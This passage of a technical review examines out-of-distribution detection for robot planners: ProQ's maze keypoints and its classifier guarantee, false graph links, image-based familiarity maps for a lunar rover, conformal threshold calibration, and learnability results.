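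Planning improved too, although the planner never used the novelty score. Success rose from 45% to 51% on PushT, from 58% to 74% on TwoRoom and from 48% to 51% on Cube. On the half of the TwoRoom episodes farthest from the training data, success rose from 41% to 61%. The new anti-collapse term alone raised success to 74% on TwoRoom, while the distance term alone produced nearly all of the gain on the other two tasks. All these results come from a single training seed.

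Fang and colleagues scored latent states of images the robot had observed, but a planner has to judge states that exist only in the world model's predictions. A model whose predictions depend too little on the actions can predict a familiar state for almost any plan. When Tian and colleagues applied a range of OOD scores to predicted trajectories, none separated failing plans from working ones with an AUROC above 0.63.

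## How is the boundary traced in a maze?

In a maze, the walls correspond to the boundary of the training data, so anyone can look for a classifier's mistakes by laying its output over the floor plan. Kobanda and colleagues did this for ProQ, their keypoint planner, on PointMaze, where a ball rolls along corridors and its state is just its position. ProQ plans with learned distances instead of a world model, and the classifier keeps its keypoints out of the walls.

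A small example is a maze shaped like a horseshoe. Two corridors, each 10 units long, run from left to right, the lower one at heights 0 to 2 and the upper one at heights 4 to 6. A wall fills the space between them except for the last 2 units on the right, where a passage joins the corridors. The points (2, 1) and (2, 5) are on opposite sides of the wall. They are 4 units apart in a straight line, but the shortest route around the end of the wall is 14.2 units long.

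### Distances that go around walls

ProQ's encoder turns the two coordinates into a latent state of 16 numbers. To keep the latent states from collapsing, one penalty applies when any of the 16 numbers varies too little across a batch of states, and another applies when two of them rise and fall together.

A distance network then turns each latent state into a table of 64 rows with 8 numbers each, and compares the tables row by row. Wherever a number is larger at the destination than at the start, the two values form an interval. The row's distance is the total length its intervals cover, counting overlaps once. With rows of only two numbers, a start of (1, 4) and a destination of (3, 5) give the intervals 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, so the distance is 3. In the reverse direction no number increases, so the distance is 0. The final distance is a weighted mix of the largest and the average row distance.

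Distances of this kind can differ by direction, but they always satisfy the triangle inequality, which means a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct distance. Training keeps consecutive recorded states at most about one step apart and pushes random pairs of states away from each other. Two states joined by 20 recorded steps can then be at most about 20 apart. The distance between them grows until it is limited by the shortest chain of recorded steps. For (2, 1) and (2, 5), that chain runs around the end of the wall.

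### Negatives in the wall and in the corridor

To make negatives, ProQ draws two recorded states *s* and *g* and blends their coordinates in two ways:

- Interpolation gives (1 − α)*s* + α*g*, a point on the line between them.
- Extrapolation gives (1 + β)*s* − β*g*, a point on the same line but beyond *s*.

Both α and β are random numbers between 0 and 1. If *s* is (2, 5) and *g* is (2, 1), interpolation with α = 0.5 gives (2, 3), in the middle of the wall. Extrapolation with β = 0.5 gives (2, 7), outside the maze.

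However, many blends land in corridors instead of walls. The midpoint of (1, 1) and (7, 1) is (4, 1), in the middle of the lower corridor, and the loss still treats it as a negative. The classifier can tolerate this because its ideal output, ψ = λ*p*/(λ*p* + *q*), depends on the density of data (*p*) relative to that of negatives (*q*). Suppose negatives are ten times as dense as data at (4, 1). With a weight of λ = 1, the ideal output would be 0.09, and the corridor would look like wall. With λ = 1,000, near the value that ProQ's training settled on, it is 0.99. In the wall, where there are no data, it stays at 0.

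This procedure depends on blends being meaningful, as they are for positions, where the midpoint between two positions is another position. Blending two camera images produces a double exposure, so a classifier trained on such blends could succeed by recognising double exposures without learning anything about walls.

### Spreading out the keypoints

ProQ starts with 100 random recorded states as keypoints. It leaves them in place for the first 100,000 of its million training steps, while the networks settle, and then moves them to reduce the sum of two terms:

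- repulsion: Σ 1/(*d*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) + ε), summed over all pairs of keypoints
- barrier: −λ Σ log ψ(*z*ₖ), summed over all keypoints

The repulsion term is modeled on the energy of electric charges with the same sign, which push each other apart. The barrier adds almost nothing where ψ is close to 1 but rises steeply as a keypoint enters a wall. Its weight λ also adapts, to keep the keypoints in-distribution on average. The networks stay fixed during these updates, so the keypoints can spread out only by moving.

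Four keypoints on a line 10 units long, with barriers at both ends, settle at 0, 3.2, 6.8 and 10, which is almost even. Without the barriers, they would keep moving apart forever. Kobanda and colleagues prove that a lowest-energy arrangement exists and that no two keypoints coincide in it. They expect the keypoints to spread evenly, but their proof doesn't establish this. Charges on a flat metal disc collect near the rim, so keypoints in a wide hall might similarly gather along the walls.

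### From keypoints to a route

When the user sets a goal, the planner adds it as a 101st node and links every pair of nodes whose predicted distance is at most 100. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm takes each node *k* in turn and checks, for every pair *i* and *j*, whether the route through *k* is shorter than the best route found so far. About a million checks (101³) give the shortest distances between all nodes. The planner needs to repeat this calculation only when the goal changes.

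A policy chooses the actions that take the agent to the next keypoint. It learns to copy recorded actions, each weighted by exp(5*A*), where *A* is how many steps closer the action brought the agent to a nearby goal. An action that gained half a step counts about 150 times as much as one that lost half a step. The training goals typically lie within a few hundred steps on the same recording, so the policy doesn't have to learn the whole maze.

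### Maps and success rates

The mazes and datasets come from *OGBench*, a benchmark by Park, Frans and colleagues (2024). *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) describes the Giant maze as twice the size of the Large one. The Teleport maze is the same size as Large but has portals that move the agent to a random exit. Each maze has two datasets of a million transitions. The "navigate" data contain long runs, and the "stitch" data contain runs of only 200 steps, which a planner must join to reach distant goals.

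On the Medium, Large and Giant mazes, the classifier's output is close to 1 along the corridors and close to 0 in the walls and outside the maze. The boundary follows the walls in all three training runs, and the keypoints are spread almost evenly along the corridors. On Teleport, the portal entrances get intermediate values, probably because the agent leaves them immediately and few recorded states lie there. The keypoints are also less evenly spaced and vary more between runs. These observations come from looking at the maps, because the paper gives no AUROC or error rate for the classifier. The paper's captions are inconsistent about what the colours mean, so this description follows the definition of ψ.

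The evaluation compares ProQ's success rates with those of six baselines, including plain imitation, methods that learn values for each goal, and a hierarchical method that chooses its own subgoals.

| Maze and data | ProQ | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, navigate | 100% | 82% |
| Medium, stitch | 99% | 80% |
| Large, navigate | 99% | 86% |
| Large, stitch | 99% | 84% |
| Giant, navigate | 92% | 68% |
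| Giant, stitch | 99% | 50% |
| Teleport, navigate | 43% | 45% |
| Teleport, stitch | 35% | 44% |

The best baseline on the first six rows is Quasimetric RL, which learns the same kind of directed distance but has no keypoints. The gap between it and ProQ therefore reflects the combined effect of the graph, the keypoints and a different policy, not the effect of the classifier alone. ProQ's lower score on Giant with the longer runs may come from its policy, which Kobanda and colleagues suspect learned imprecise control from those runs.

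Only one experiment removes the classifier's barrier, and the paper shows the result only as a picture. Without the barrier, repulsion drove many keypoints far outside the Giant maze. Kobanda and colleagues explain that the planner can then route through points outside the maze and underestimate travel times. This is plausible, because the recordings don't determine distances there. But the paper gives no success rate for the planner without the barrier, so we don't know how much the classifier contributes to the 92% and 99%.

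A more recent planner suggests that other designs can work without an OOD classifier. Branch-aware Graph Planning, by Bae and colleagues, has no such classifier and uses recorded states as landmarks, so no landmark can lie inside a wall. It reached 96% and 99% on Giant tasks, using the best settings found in a search. A graph alone is not enough, though, since another graph planner in the same comparison scored 3% and 0% on those tasks.

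### Portals that look familiar

The two planners differ most on Teleport, where Branch-aware Graph Planning scored 99% and 98%. The maze has two portal entrances, each leading at random to one of three exits, some of which can be dead ends. The recordings include lucky trips that came out near the goal. A planner that treats these as typical will send the agent into a portal and fail most of the time. Park and colleagues note that many offline methods assume a deterministic world and become too optimistic in a random one.

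An OOD classifier can't correct this mistake, because the risk comes from the random transition between the corridors, the exits and the dead end. These places appear in the data, so a perfect classifier would accept them all.

Bae and colleagues change the weights of the graph's links instead. For a link from landmark *i* to landmark *j*, the planner looks at every place the recordings reach after *j*. It averages how much farther these places are from the goal than *i* is, counting any closer place as zero. If the goal is unreachable from even one of them, the average becomes infinite and the link disappears.

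They tested this cost on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot replaces the ball. On its Teleport maze, the full method succeeded in 91.2% of trials. Success fell to 44.3% with an ordinary learned distance as the link cost, and to 69.4% with the original link cost but randomly chosen landmarks. The link cost therefore mattered more than the choice of landmarks here.

### A guarantee for the boundary

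Kobanda and colleagues support their maps with a theorem. Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's output at position *x*, after encoding. The theorem assumes the following:

1. Every reachable position has a recorded state within a distance ε.
2. Every position within a distance *D* of the data has a negative within ε, where *D* is the largest distance between two recorded states.
3. Moving by a distance *r* changes *f* by at most *Lr*. The number *L*, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how steeply the output can change.
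4. After training, *f* is at least 1 − δ at every recorded state.

Let *m* be the highest output at any negative that lies at least η from the data. The theorem then promises that

- *f* ≥ 1 − δ − *Lε* at every reachable position, and
- *f* ≤ *m* + *Lε* at every position between η and *D* from the data.

The lower bound holds because every reachable position lies within ε of a recorded state whose output is at least 1 − δ, and moving from that state to the position changes the output by at most *Lε*.

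The upper bound works the same way, starting from a nearby negative whose output is at most *m*. The published proof has a small gap because the only negative near a position exactly η from the data may be slightly closer to the data than η, where the output may exceed *m*. Requiring the position to be at least η + ε from the data closes the gap.

Neither bound is useful unless *m* is small, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is. The large weight λ even favours high outputs near the boundary. Kobanda and colleagues say that training makes *m* small in practice, but they don't report its value.

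### Thin walls and extra dimensions

How strong is the guarantee with actual numbers? Suppose δ = 0.05, *m* = 0.10 and ε = 0.01, and recorded states reach right up to both sides of a wall of thickness *w*. The output must then fall from at least 1 − δ at the wall's surface to at most *m* at its centre, over a distance of *w*/2. This requires a slope of

*L* ≥ 2(1 − δ − *m*)/*w* = 1.7/*w*

A thinner wall needs a larger *L*, but a larger *L* weakens both bounds. The table uses the smallest *L* that each wall allows.

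| Wall thickness | Smallest *L* | Lower bound in corridors | Upper bound in the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.04 | 42.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 85 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

With the thickest wall, any threshold between 0.12 and 0.93 separates corridor from wall. At a thickness of 0.04, the two bounds meet. For thinner walls, the theorem doesn't rule out a wall point scoring higher than a corridor point. The bounds separate only if *Lε* is less than (1 − δ − *m*)/2. Combining this with the required slope gives *w* > 4ε, so a wall must be more than four times as thick as the largest gap in the data.

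Real networks may be much steeper than necessary. The usual estimate of *L* multiplies how much each layer can stretch distances. The encoder and classifier have eight layers of weights between them, so if each could double a distance, the estimate would be 2⁸ = 256. With ε = 0.01, *Lε* would then be 2.56, and the theorem would not constrain an output between 0 and 1. Kobanda and colleagues mention ways to keep weights small, but too small a slope would blur the thin walls.

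Dense data, like dense negatives, require too many points when the state has many dimensions. According to *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, the AntMaze robot's state has 29 numbers, so a grid with a spacing of 0.01 would need 10⁵⁸ points per unit of volume.

ProQ's negatives don't meet the theorem's second assumption either, because the blends leave gaps in more than two dimensions. For example, if three very narrow corridors start at the same corner and run east, north and straight up, any line through two recorded states lies in a plane that contains two of the corridors. No blend lands in the open space between all three, so the loss never lowers the output there.

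Even in two dimensions, the blends don't reach as far as the theorem requires. The theorem assumes negatives in every direction out to *D*, the largest distance between recorded states. In the horseshoe maze, *D* is about 11.7, measured from corner to corner, but the maze is only 6 units high, so extrapolation can reach at most 6 units above it. The theorem therefore describes an idealised sampler, not the one that produced the maps. This gap probably matters little for ProQ, because its keypoints start in the corridors and would have to cross a region full of negatives to get beyond them.

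### Good nodes with a false link between them

The classifier checks individual keypoints but not the links between them. In the horseshoe maze, (2, 1) and (2, 5) are both familiar. If the distance network wrongly estimates that they are 5 steps apart, the planner will link them and send the agent into the wall.

ProQ's limit of 100 on link length only partly protects against false links. It removes long links, whose predicted distances are the least reliable. But a false link is dangerous because its predicted distance is too short, so one with a predicted length of 5 passes the limit. Kobanda and colleagues show two plans in the Giant maze that follow the corridors, but they don't count false links.

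Running the classifier at several points along the straight line between two keypoints would catch the link through the wall. But it would also reject a correct link between two keypoints on either side of a corner, because the straight line cuts through the wall while the policy would go around.

A graph with fewer nodes has far fewer pairs that could be falsely linked. *Search on the Replay Buffer*, the 2019 planner by Eysenbach and colleagues, used 1,000 stored observations, which form 999,000 directed pairs. If one estimate in 100,000 were badly wrong, that graph would contain about ten false links. ProQ's 100 keypoints form 9,900 pairs, so at the same error rate its graph would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing a false link.

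Eysenbach and colleagues set their own limit on link length to 3 steps when they tested navigation in simulated houses. Success fell if the limit was too low, because the graph had no path to the goal, or too high, because the graph included more false links.

The other defence was to combine three distance networks. Suppose the networks estimate 2, 30 and 30 steps for the same pair. The maximum is 30 and the average is about 21, both far above the limit of 3, so one network's mistake can't create a link. This may explain why the maximum and the average worked about equally well. Combining the networks raised success by 10 to 20 percentage points for goals at least 10 steps away. The networks had to be fully separate, because when they shared their image-processing layers, they tended to make the same mistakes and the false links returned.

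These defences failed when the walls were thin. Emmons, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning*, thinned the walls of a maze so that nearby coordinates could lie on opposite sides. Search on the Replay Buffer then created links through the walls and reached only 28% of its goals, while their own method reached 100%. Their method merges two states into one node only if they have about the same distances to and from every other node. Two points on opposite sides of a wall usually fail this test because they are close to different places. The method also keeps only a few links per node, and whenever the agent fails to follow a link, the method deletes that link and plans again.

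The deletions seem to matter most. In a separate task with camera images, the full method reached 38% of its goals before any deletions and 93% after a million steps of trial and error. With randomly chosen nodes, the figures were 31% and 65%. In the thin-walled maze, Search on the Replay Buffer still reached only 28% after 400,000 steps of the same deletion process, because its dense graph contained too many false links to remove one at a time.

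This solution isn't available during offline training, because the agent can't test a link without acting. After deployment, an offline planner could still delete links that fail, if a failed attempt is harmless. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores any damage the agent might do on the way to its goal.

### Familiar regions in camera images

A robot in the open has no floor plan to compare with a map of familiar states, and its input is an image instead of a position. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) mark the boundary within the image, using a method called PaRCE that works without artificial negative examples. They tested it on a simulated lunar vehicle that had learned to recognise kinds of terrain, such as smooth ground and crater edges, but had never seen an astronaut or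 a ladder.

PaRCE first divides the camera image into segments. It blanks out one segment at a time, and a network trained on familiar images fills in the missing part from its surroundings. The network restores an unfamiliar object, such as an astronaut, less accurately than a familiar patch of ground. The method then converts the average error in the segment into a score between 0 and 1, based on the network's errors on familiar images.

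The conversion doesn't lower the score noticeably until an error is about twice the usual size. For example, with one kind of terrain, a typical error of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives a score of 0.95 for an error of 2, about 0.5 for 2.33, and almost 0 for 3.

On the lunar images, the scores separated unfamiliar pixels from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.976. A threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pixels also wrongly flagged about 6% of the familiar ones in the same images. An existing method, PaDiM, was about as accurate and took 0.05 seconds per image instead of 0.42. Pohland and Tomlin prefer their own scores because they always lie between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to set a threshold.

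The planner uses the map as follows:

1. Sample 128 possible paths, each covering the next 6 seconds.
2. Project each path onto the camera image.
3. Find the lowest score in the area that the vehicle would cover along the path.
4. Discard every path whose lowest score is below 0.8.
5. Follow the remaining path that makes the best progress towards the goal, or back up and turn if none remains.

This check covers the whole path, whereas ProQ's classifier checks only the end point. A path that starts and ends in familiar states but passes through an astronaut fails the check.

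Pohland and Tomlin compared six controllers in five scenarios, with ten trials of each. Their summary figures don't match their results for the individual scenarios, so the table gives both. A trial can count as both a success and a collision if the vehicle hits something and still reaches its goal.

| Controller | Success (summary) | Success (scenario average) | Collisions (summary) | Collisions (scenario average) |
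|---|---|---|---|---|
| No familiarity score | 62% | 62% | 70% | 70% |
| Whole-image score, turn away | 10% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Regional map, turn away | 90% | 84% | 10% | 8% |
| Regional map, discard paths | 88% | 92% | 8% | 16% |
| Both scores, turn away | 88% | 76% | 2% | 10% |
| Both scores, discard paths | 100% | 92% | 4% | 14% |

In both sets of figures, the regional map prevents most collisions and raises the success rate, because the vehicle can drive around an unfamiliar object when it knows where the object is. A single score for the whole image also prevents collisions, but the vehicle turns away whenever anything unfamiliar is in view, and it ran out of time in 90% of trials.

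The ranking of the four controllers with regional maps is less certain. Discarding paths had its clearest advantage when the vehicle had to drive between two sets of ladders. The path-discarding controller with both scores succeeded in nine of ten trials there, while turning away never succeeded. But the same controller collided in half of its trials when the vehicle had to drive around the ladders.

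Some collisions happen because the map covers only the camera's current field of view. The vehicle doesn't store the locations of unfamiliar objects, so it can hit a ladder that has just left that field of view.

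## How is the line between familiar and unfamiliar set?

A detector returns a continuous score, but a planner needs a yes-or-no answer to decide whether to discard a plan or hand over control. A state therefore counts as OOD if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar states but also flags more familiar ones. The right value also depends on the detector, because a distance to the nearest training states may run from 0 to 40, while a classifier's output always lies between 0 and 1.

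A developer who has enough examples of unfamiliar states could try several thresholds and count how often the detector rejects familiar states and accepts unfamiliar ones at each. When there are too few examples, the usual method is conformal calibration, which controls only how often the detector rejects familiar states.

### Calibrating on familiar scores

Let α be the share of familiar states that the detector should accept. Calibration then takes four steps:

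1. Hold back *n* recorded states when training the world model and the detector.
2. Compute the OOD score of each one.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)α⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

For 99 scores and α = 0.9, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 2.7, the detector flags every state that scores above 2.7. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), like most of the literature, uses α for the share of rejected states instead, so its threshold is the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest.

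Suppose a new familiar state arrives from the same source as the other 99. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. The detector accepts the state if its score ranks in the first 90, so the probability of acceptance is 90% (or slightly more if scores can tie). This holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of detector, as long as the scores are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely.

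The 90% acceptance rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With any one set of 99 scores, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with nine scores by about 9 points. With eight scores, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold has to be infinite and the detector accepts everything.

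### What the guarantee leaves out

Calibration guarantees that the detector rarely rejects familiar inputs, but not that it catches unfamiliar ones. For example, a detector that ignores the state and returns a random number between 0 and 1 would get a threshold near 0.9. It would accept 90% of familiar states, as intended, but also 90% of states inside walls. The probability that a flagged state is unfamiliar also depends on how common unfamiliar states are, so a flag doesn't mean that the state is 90% likely to be unfamiliar.

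A developer who has recordings of failures can calibrate on those instead. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that must not spill a bottle. For each recorded spill, the method finds the short action sequence that caused it and takes the highest spill probability the world model predicts during that sequence. It then sets the threshold so that a new spill-causing sequence would exceed it with a chosen probability. This guarantee covers catching failures, but only failures like the recorded ones, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

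### Why single steps are the wrong unit

The ranking argument assumes that all orderings of the scores are equally likely, which is not true for consecutive steps of one trajectory. A robot in a dim corridor will still be there a moment later, so after nine high scores in a row the tenth is probably high too. As a result, 10,000 scores from 100 trajectories carry much less information than 10,000 independent scores.

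One response is to keep the single steps and calculate how much the dependence between them can lower the acceptance rate. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) bounds this loss by how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when blocks of time steps are swapped. The bound is useful if the influence of past steps fades quickly. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) describes a simple process, driven by coin tosses, for which the bound gives no guarantee once the number of scores exceeds 1/(1 − α), or ten scores for α = 0.9.

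Even if steps were independent, a per-step guarantee would be weak for a whole trajectory. If the detector flags 10% of familiar steps, a trajectory of 100 familiar steps has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing without a false alarm.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrate over whole trajectories instead. Their safety filter, UNISafe, uses the disagreement of an ensemble as its OOD score. Trajectories recorded separately under the same conditions are exchangeable, even though the steps within them are not. The method needs one number per trajectory, so it takes two quantiles, one inside the other:

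- For each trajectory, find the score that a chosen share *b* of its steps do not exceed.
- Sort these numbers across the *N* trajectories and take the one at position ⌈(*N* + 1)*a*⌉ as the threshold.

The probability is then at least *a* that at least a fraction *b* of the steps in a new familiar trajectory are at or below the threshold.

For example, suppose there are nine trajectories of ten steps each, with *b* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.8. The inner quantile is then the ninth-lowest of ten scores, or the second-highest.

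| Trajectory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-highest score | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Highest score | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The outer position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score in the first row, 0.41. With this threshold, at least 80% of new familiar trajectories will have at most one flagged step. Setting *b* = 1 instead uses each trajectory's highest score, which raises the threshold to 0.80. At least 80% of familiar trajectories will then have no flagged steps, but an unfamiliar state with a score of 0.6 will not be flagged either.

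The threshold nearly doubles because trajectories 2 and 6 each contain a single spike. Seo and colleagues found that noise in the ensemble produces such spikes, so using the highest score made the detector miss too many OOD transitions. They set both shares to 95% in simulation, with 500 calibration trajectories for a car and 100 for a robot arm that pulls a block from a stack. For a real arm playing Jenga, they had 30 trajectories and set both shares to 90%. In the car simulation, raising or lowering the threshold from its calibrated value made the filter less accurate.

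In the Jenga setting, the guarantee allows the detector to flag every step in 10% of familiar trajectories and 10% of the steps in the others. Together, these allowances mean it can flag 19% of familiar steps on average, more than either figure suggests. A controller that stops at the first flag would also interrupt many trajectories that stay within the 10% limit.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use the highest score in each trajectory. In their car simulation, they calibrate on 1,000 trajectories with *a* = 0.99, so the threshold is the 991st-lowest maximum. Their system plans against an artificial opponent that picks the worst plausible outcome of each action, and the threshold keeps the opponent from picking impossible outcomes. A loose threshold makes sense here because a tight one would also exclude real dangers from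 planning.

### When the planner chooses the inputs

Calibration trajectories come from the policy that collected the data, which may have been a person or a simple controller. A planner visits different states, or the same states in different proportions. Suppose 5% of the recorded runs go through a narrow passage, and these runs have the highest out-of-distribution scores. A threshold that accepts 90% of recorded runs can reject all the runs through the passage without violating the guarantee. If the planner's goal lies beyond the passage, all its runs go through it, and the detector rejects every one even though the data cover them.

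Using the threshold to choose the planner's actions creates another problem. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that conformal guarantees can cover the actions of any fixed policy but become invalid once the calibrated sets are used to select the policy. The chosen plan is then no longer a random draw, because it depends on the same calibration data as the threshold.

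*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for changed proportions by weighting each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the input occurs in use than in the calibration data. In the example, the passage runs get a weight of 20 and all others get 0. Only about five of the 99 calibration runs then count, but a 90% threshold needs at least nine, so the detector has to accept everything. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a similar case, in which the ratio reaches 21 and the usual bounds divide the effective size of the calibration set by 21.

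Weighting also requires the ratio, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes is known but developers usually have to estimate. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the method typically assumes every input in use could have occurred in the calibration data. Weighting can therefore correct for familiar states that the planner visits more often, but not for states that could not have appeared in that data, because their ratio would be infinite.

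If the shift is small, the developer can accept a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the guaranteed rate falls by at most ρ when no event's probability changes by more than ρ. If the planner uses the passage in 10% of runs instead of 5%, the guarantee drops from 90% to 85%. If it always uses the passage, ρ is 0.95 and no guarantee remains. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) reduces the shift by dividing the input space into regions and calibrating each one separately. The passage would then have its own threshold, if enough runs went through it.

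Another solution is to collect new calibration data with each new policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car among pedestrians, who react to how it drives. The car runs its current plan many times, calibrates on those runs, and adds a safety margin before switching to the next plan. The margin is proportional to the change in the plan times a bound on how strongly the pedestrians can react. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar margin between successive controllers.

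Such a method needs a first policy that is known to be safe, a bound on the environment's reactions, and many real runs. The formula used by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues requires at least 150 runs of each policy for an error rate of 10% that holds with 95% confidence.

Prinster and colleagues limit how far a new policy can shift from a safe one by capping how many times more likely it may make any action. Their method raises the cap step by step, estimates the risk from weighted data from the safe policy, and stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit. They tested it on tasks including medical question answering and molecule design. The method requires a policy that gives each action a probability, whereas a search such as CEM returns a single plan.

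*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead estimates the world model's uncertainty continuously from its prediction errors during operation. The estimate adapts to unforeseen shifts, but only after the first errors occur.

### Testing transitions instead of states

An action in a familiar state can also have an unfamiliar result, for example when the floor has become slippery. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the term OOD to transitions. Under its basic definition, a transition is OOD if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. This covers both states that the agent rarely met in training and environments that have changed since.

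The definition also covers transitions whose outcome differs from the one expected after training. Purely random transitions therefore count as out-of-distribution (OOD) even if the agent has seen them thousands of times, so the portals in the Teleport maze would qualify.

The detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one reconstructs the state after a transition, given the state before it, and the reconstruction error is the OOD score. Calibration runs the trained policy for *M* more steps in the training environment and sorts all 5*M* errors. The threshold is the error at position 5*M*δ, rounded down, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The detector flags a transition as OOD if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold.

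Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, so that δ = 0.05 would catch at least 95% of OOD transitions. But the threshold depends only on the errors for familiar transitions, and δ = 0.05 puts it at the 5th percentile of those errors, so a single autoencoder would flag 95% of familiar transitions. If unfamiliar transitions have errors at least as large, it would also flag at least 95% of them, but so would a detector that flagged 95% of all transitions at random. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with many false positives.

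Using five autoencoders reduces false positives, because all five errors must reach the threshold, but it also weakens the guarantee. Even if each autoencoder catches 95% of OOD transitions, the five together are guaranteed to catch only 75%, since each may miss a different 5%. The calibration errors also come from consecutive steps, so they are not exchangeable.

The experiments used four simulated tasks with 2,000 episodes each. Half the episodes were unchanged, a quarter had random disturbances to the actions, and a quarter had altered physics, such as a pendulum under gravity between 0.1 and 50 instead of the usual 10. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of the best of four earlier detectors, excluding any not designed for the type of change being tested.

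| Task | Rare states | Best earlier detector | Changed environment | Best earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.706 |

The scores for changed environments average two kinds of change, disturbed actions and altered physics. An earlier detector, DEXTER, did better than the new one on disturbed actions in three of the four tasks, but much worse on altered physics. The new detector's main advantage is therefore that it works on both kinds of change. The results don't test the guarantee, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and the paper reports no detection rate for a chosen δ.

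### When can OOD detection be learned at all?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no method can in general guarantee both few false alarms and few misses from familiar data alone. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow. The same algorithm must do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

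An algorithm can't learn the best detector from its training data if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. In the extreme case, the two distributions are identical. If 10% of the inputs in use are then unfamiliar, the best detector accepts everything and is wrong 10% of the time. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best detector rejects everything. The training data contain no information about this percentage, so the algorithm can't determine which detector is best.

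Even without overlap, the problem remains for detectors of limited complexity. Fang, Li and colleagues show that fully connected neural networks can then learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Any latent state stored on a computer has finitely many possible values, but a state of 192 32-bit numbers has 2⁶¹⁴⁴ of them, and the network would have to be large enough to label them in almost any pattern.

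Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that unlimited complexity doesn't help either, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. A finite number of recorded states always leaves gaps between them, and the recordings don't determine whether those gaps are familiar. If a share π of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, no algorithm can keep its expected error below π(1 − π) in every case. For π = 0.5, this bound is 25%.

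Both papers also find assumptions that make detection learnable. The first three rows of the table come from Fang, Li and colleagues. The rest come from Garov and Chaudhuri, whose results also require that the two distributions do not overlap.

| Extra assumption | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The number of possible inputs is finite, and the network can label them in almost any pattern | The detector can eventually memorise the familiar inputs and reject the rest |
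| Only a finite list of familiar distributions is possible, and for each one a single detector works against all its unfamiliar counterparts | The data only have to show which item on the list is the right one |
| Familiar and unfamiliar states together fill a known region with no very thin or very dense spots, and a detector of limited complexity can separate them perfectly | Any part of the region without recordings must be unfamiliar |
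| A gap of known width τ separates familiar from unfamiliar states | The detector can safely accept everything within τ of a recorded state |
| The density of familiar states changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate | The density must fade out before the boundary, so the detector can reject places where it is low |
| The density of unfamiliar states changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Few unfamiliar states lie close to familiar ones, so the detector can accept small balls around the recordings |
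| The familiar region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), and its data have a density | The detector can accept every point that lies between recorded states |

If the developer assumes a limit on the size of the familiar region, in addition to the gap and smoothness assumptions, they can calculate in advance how much data will be enough. For convex regions, even this limit does not make that calculation possible.

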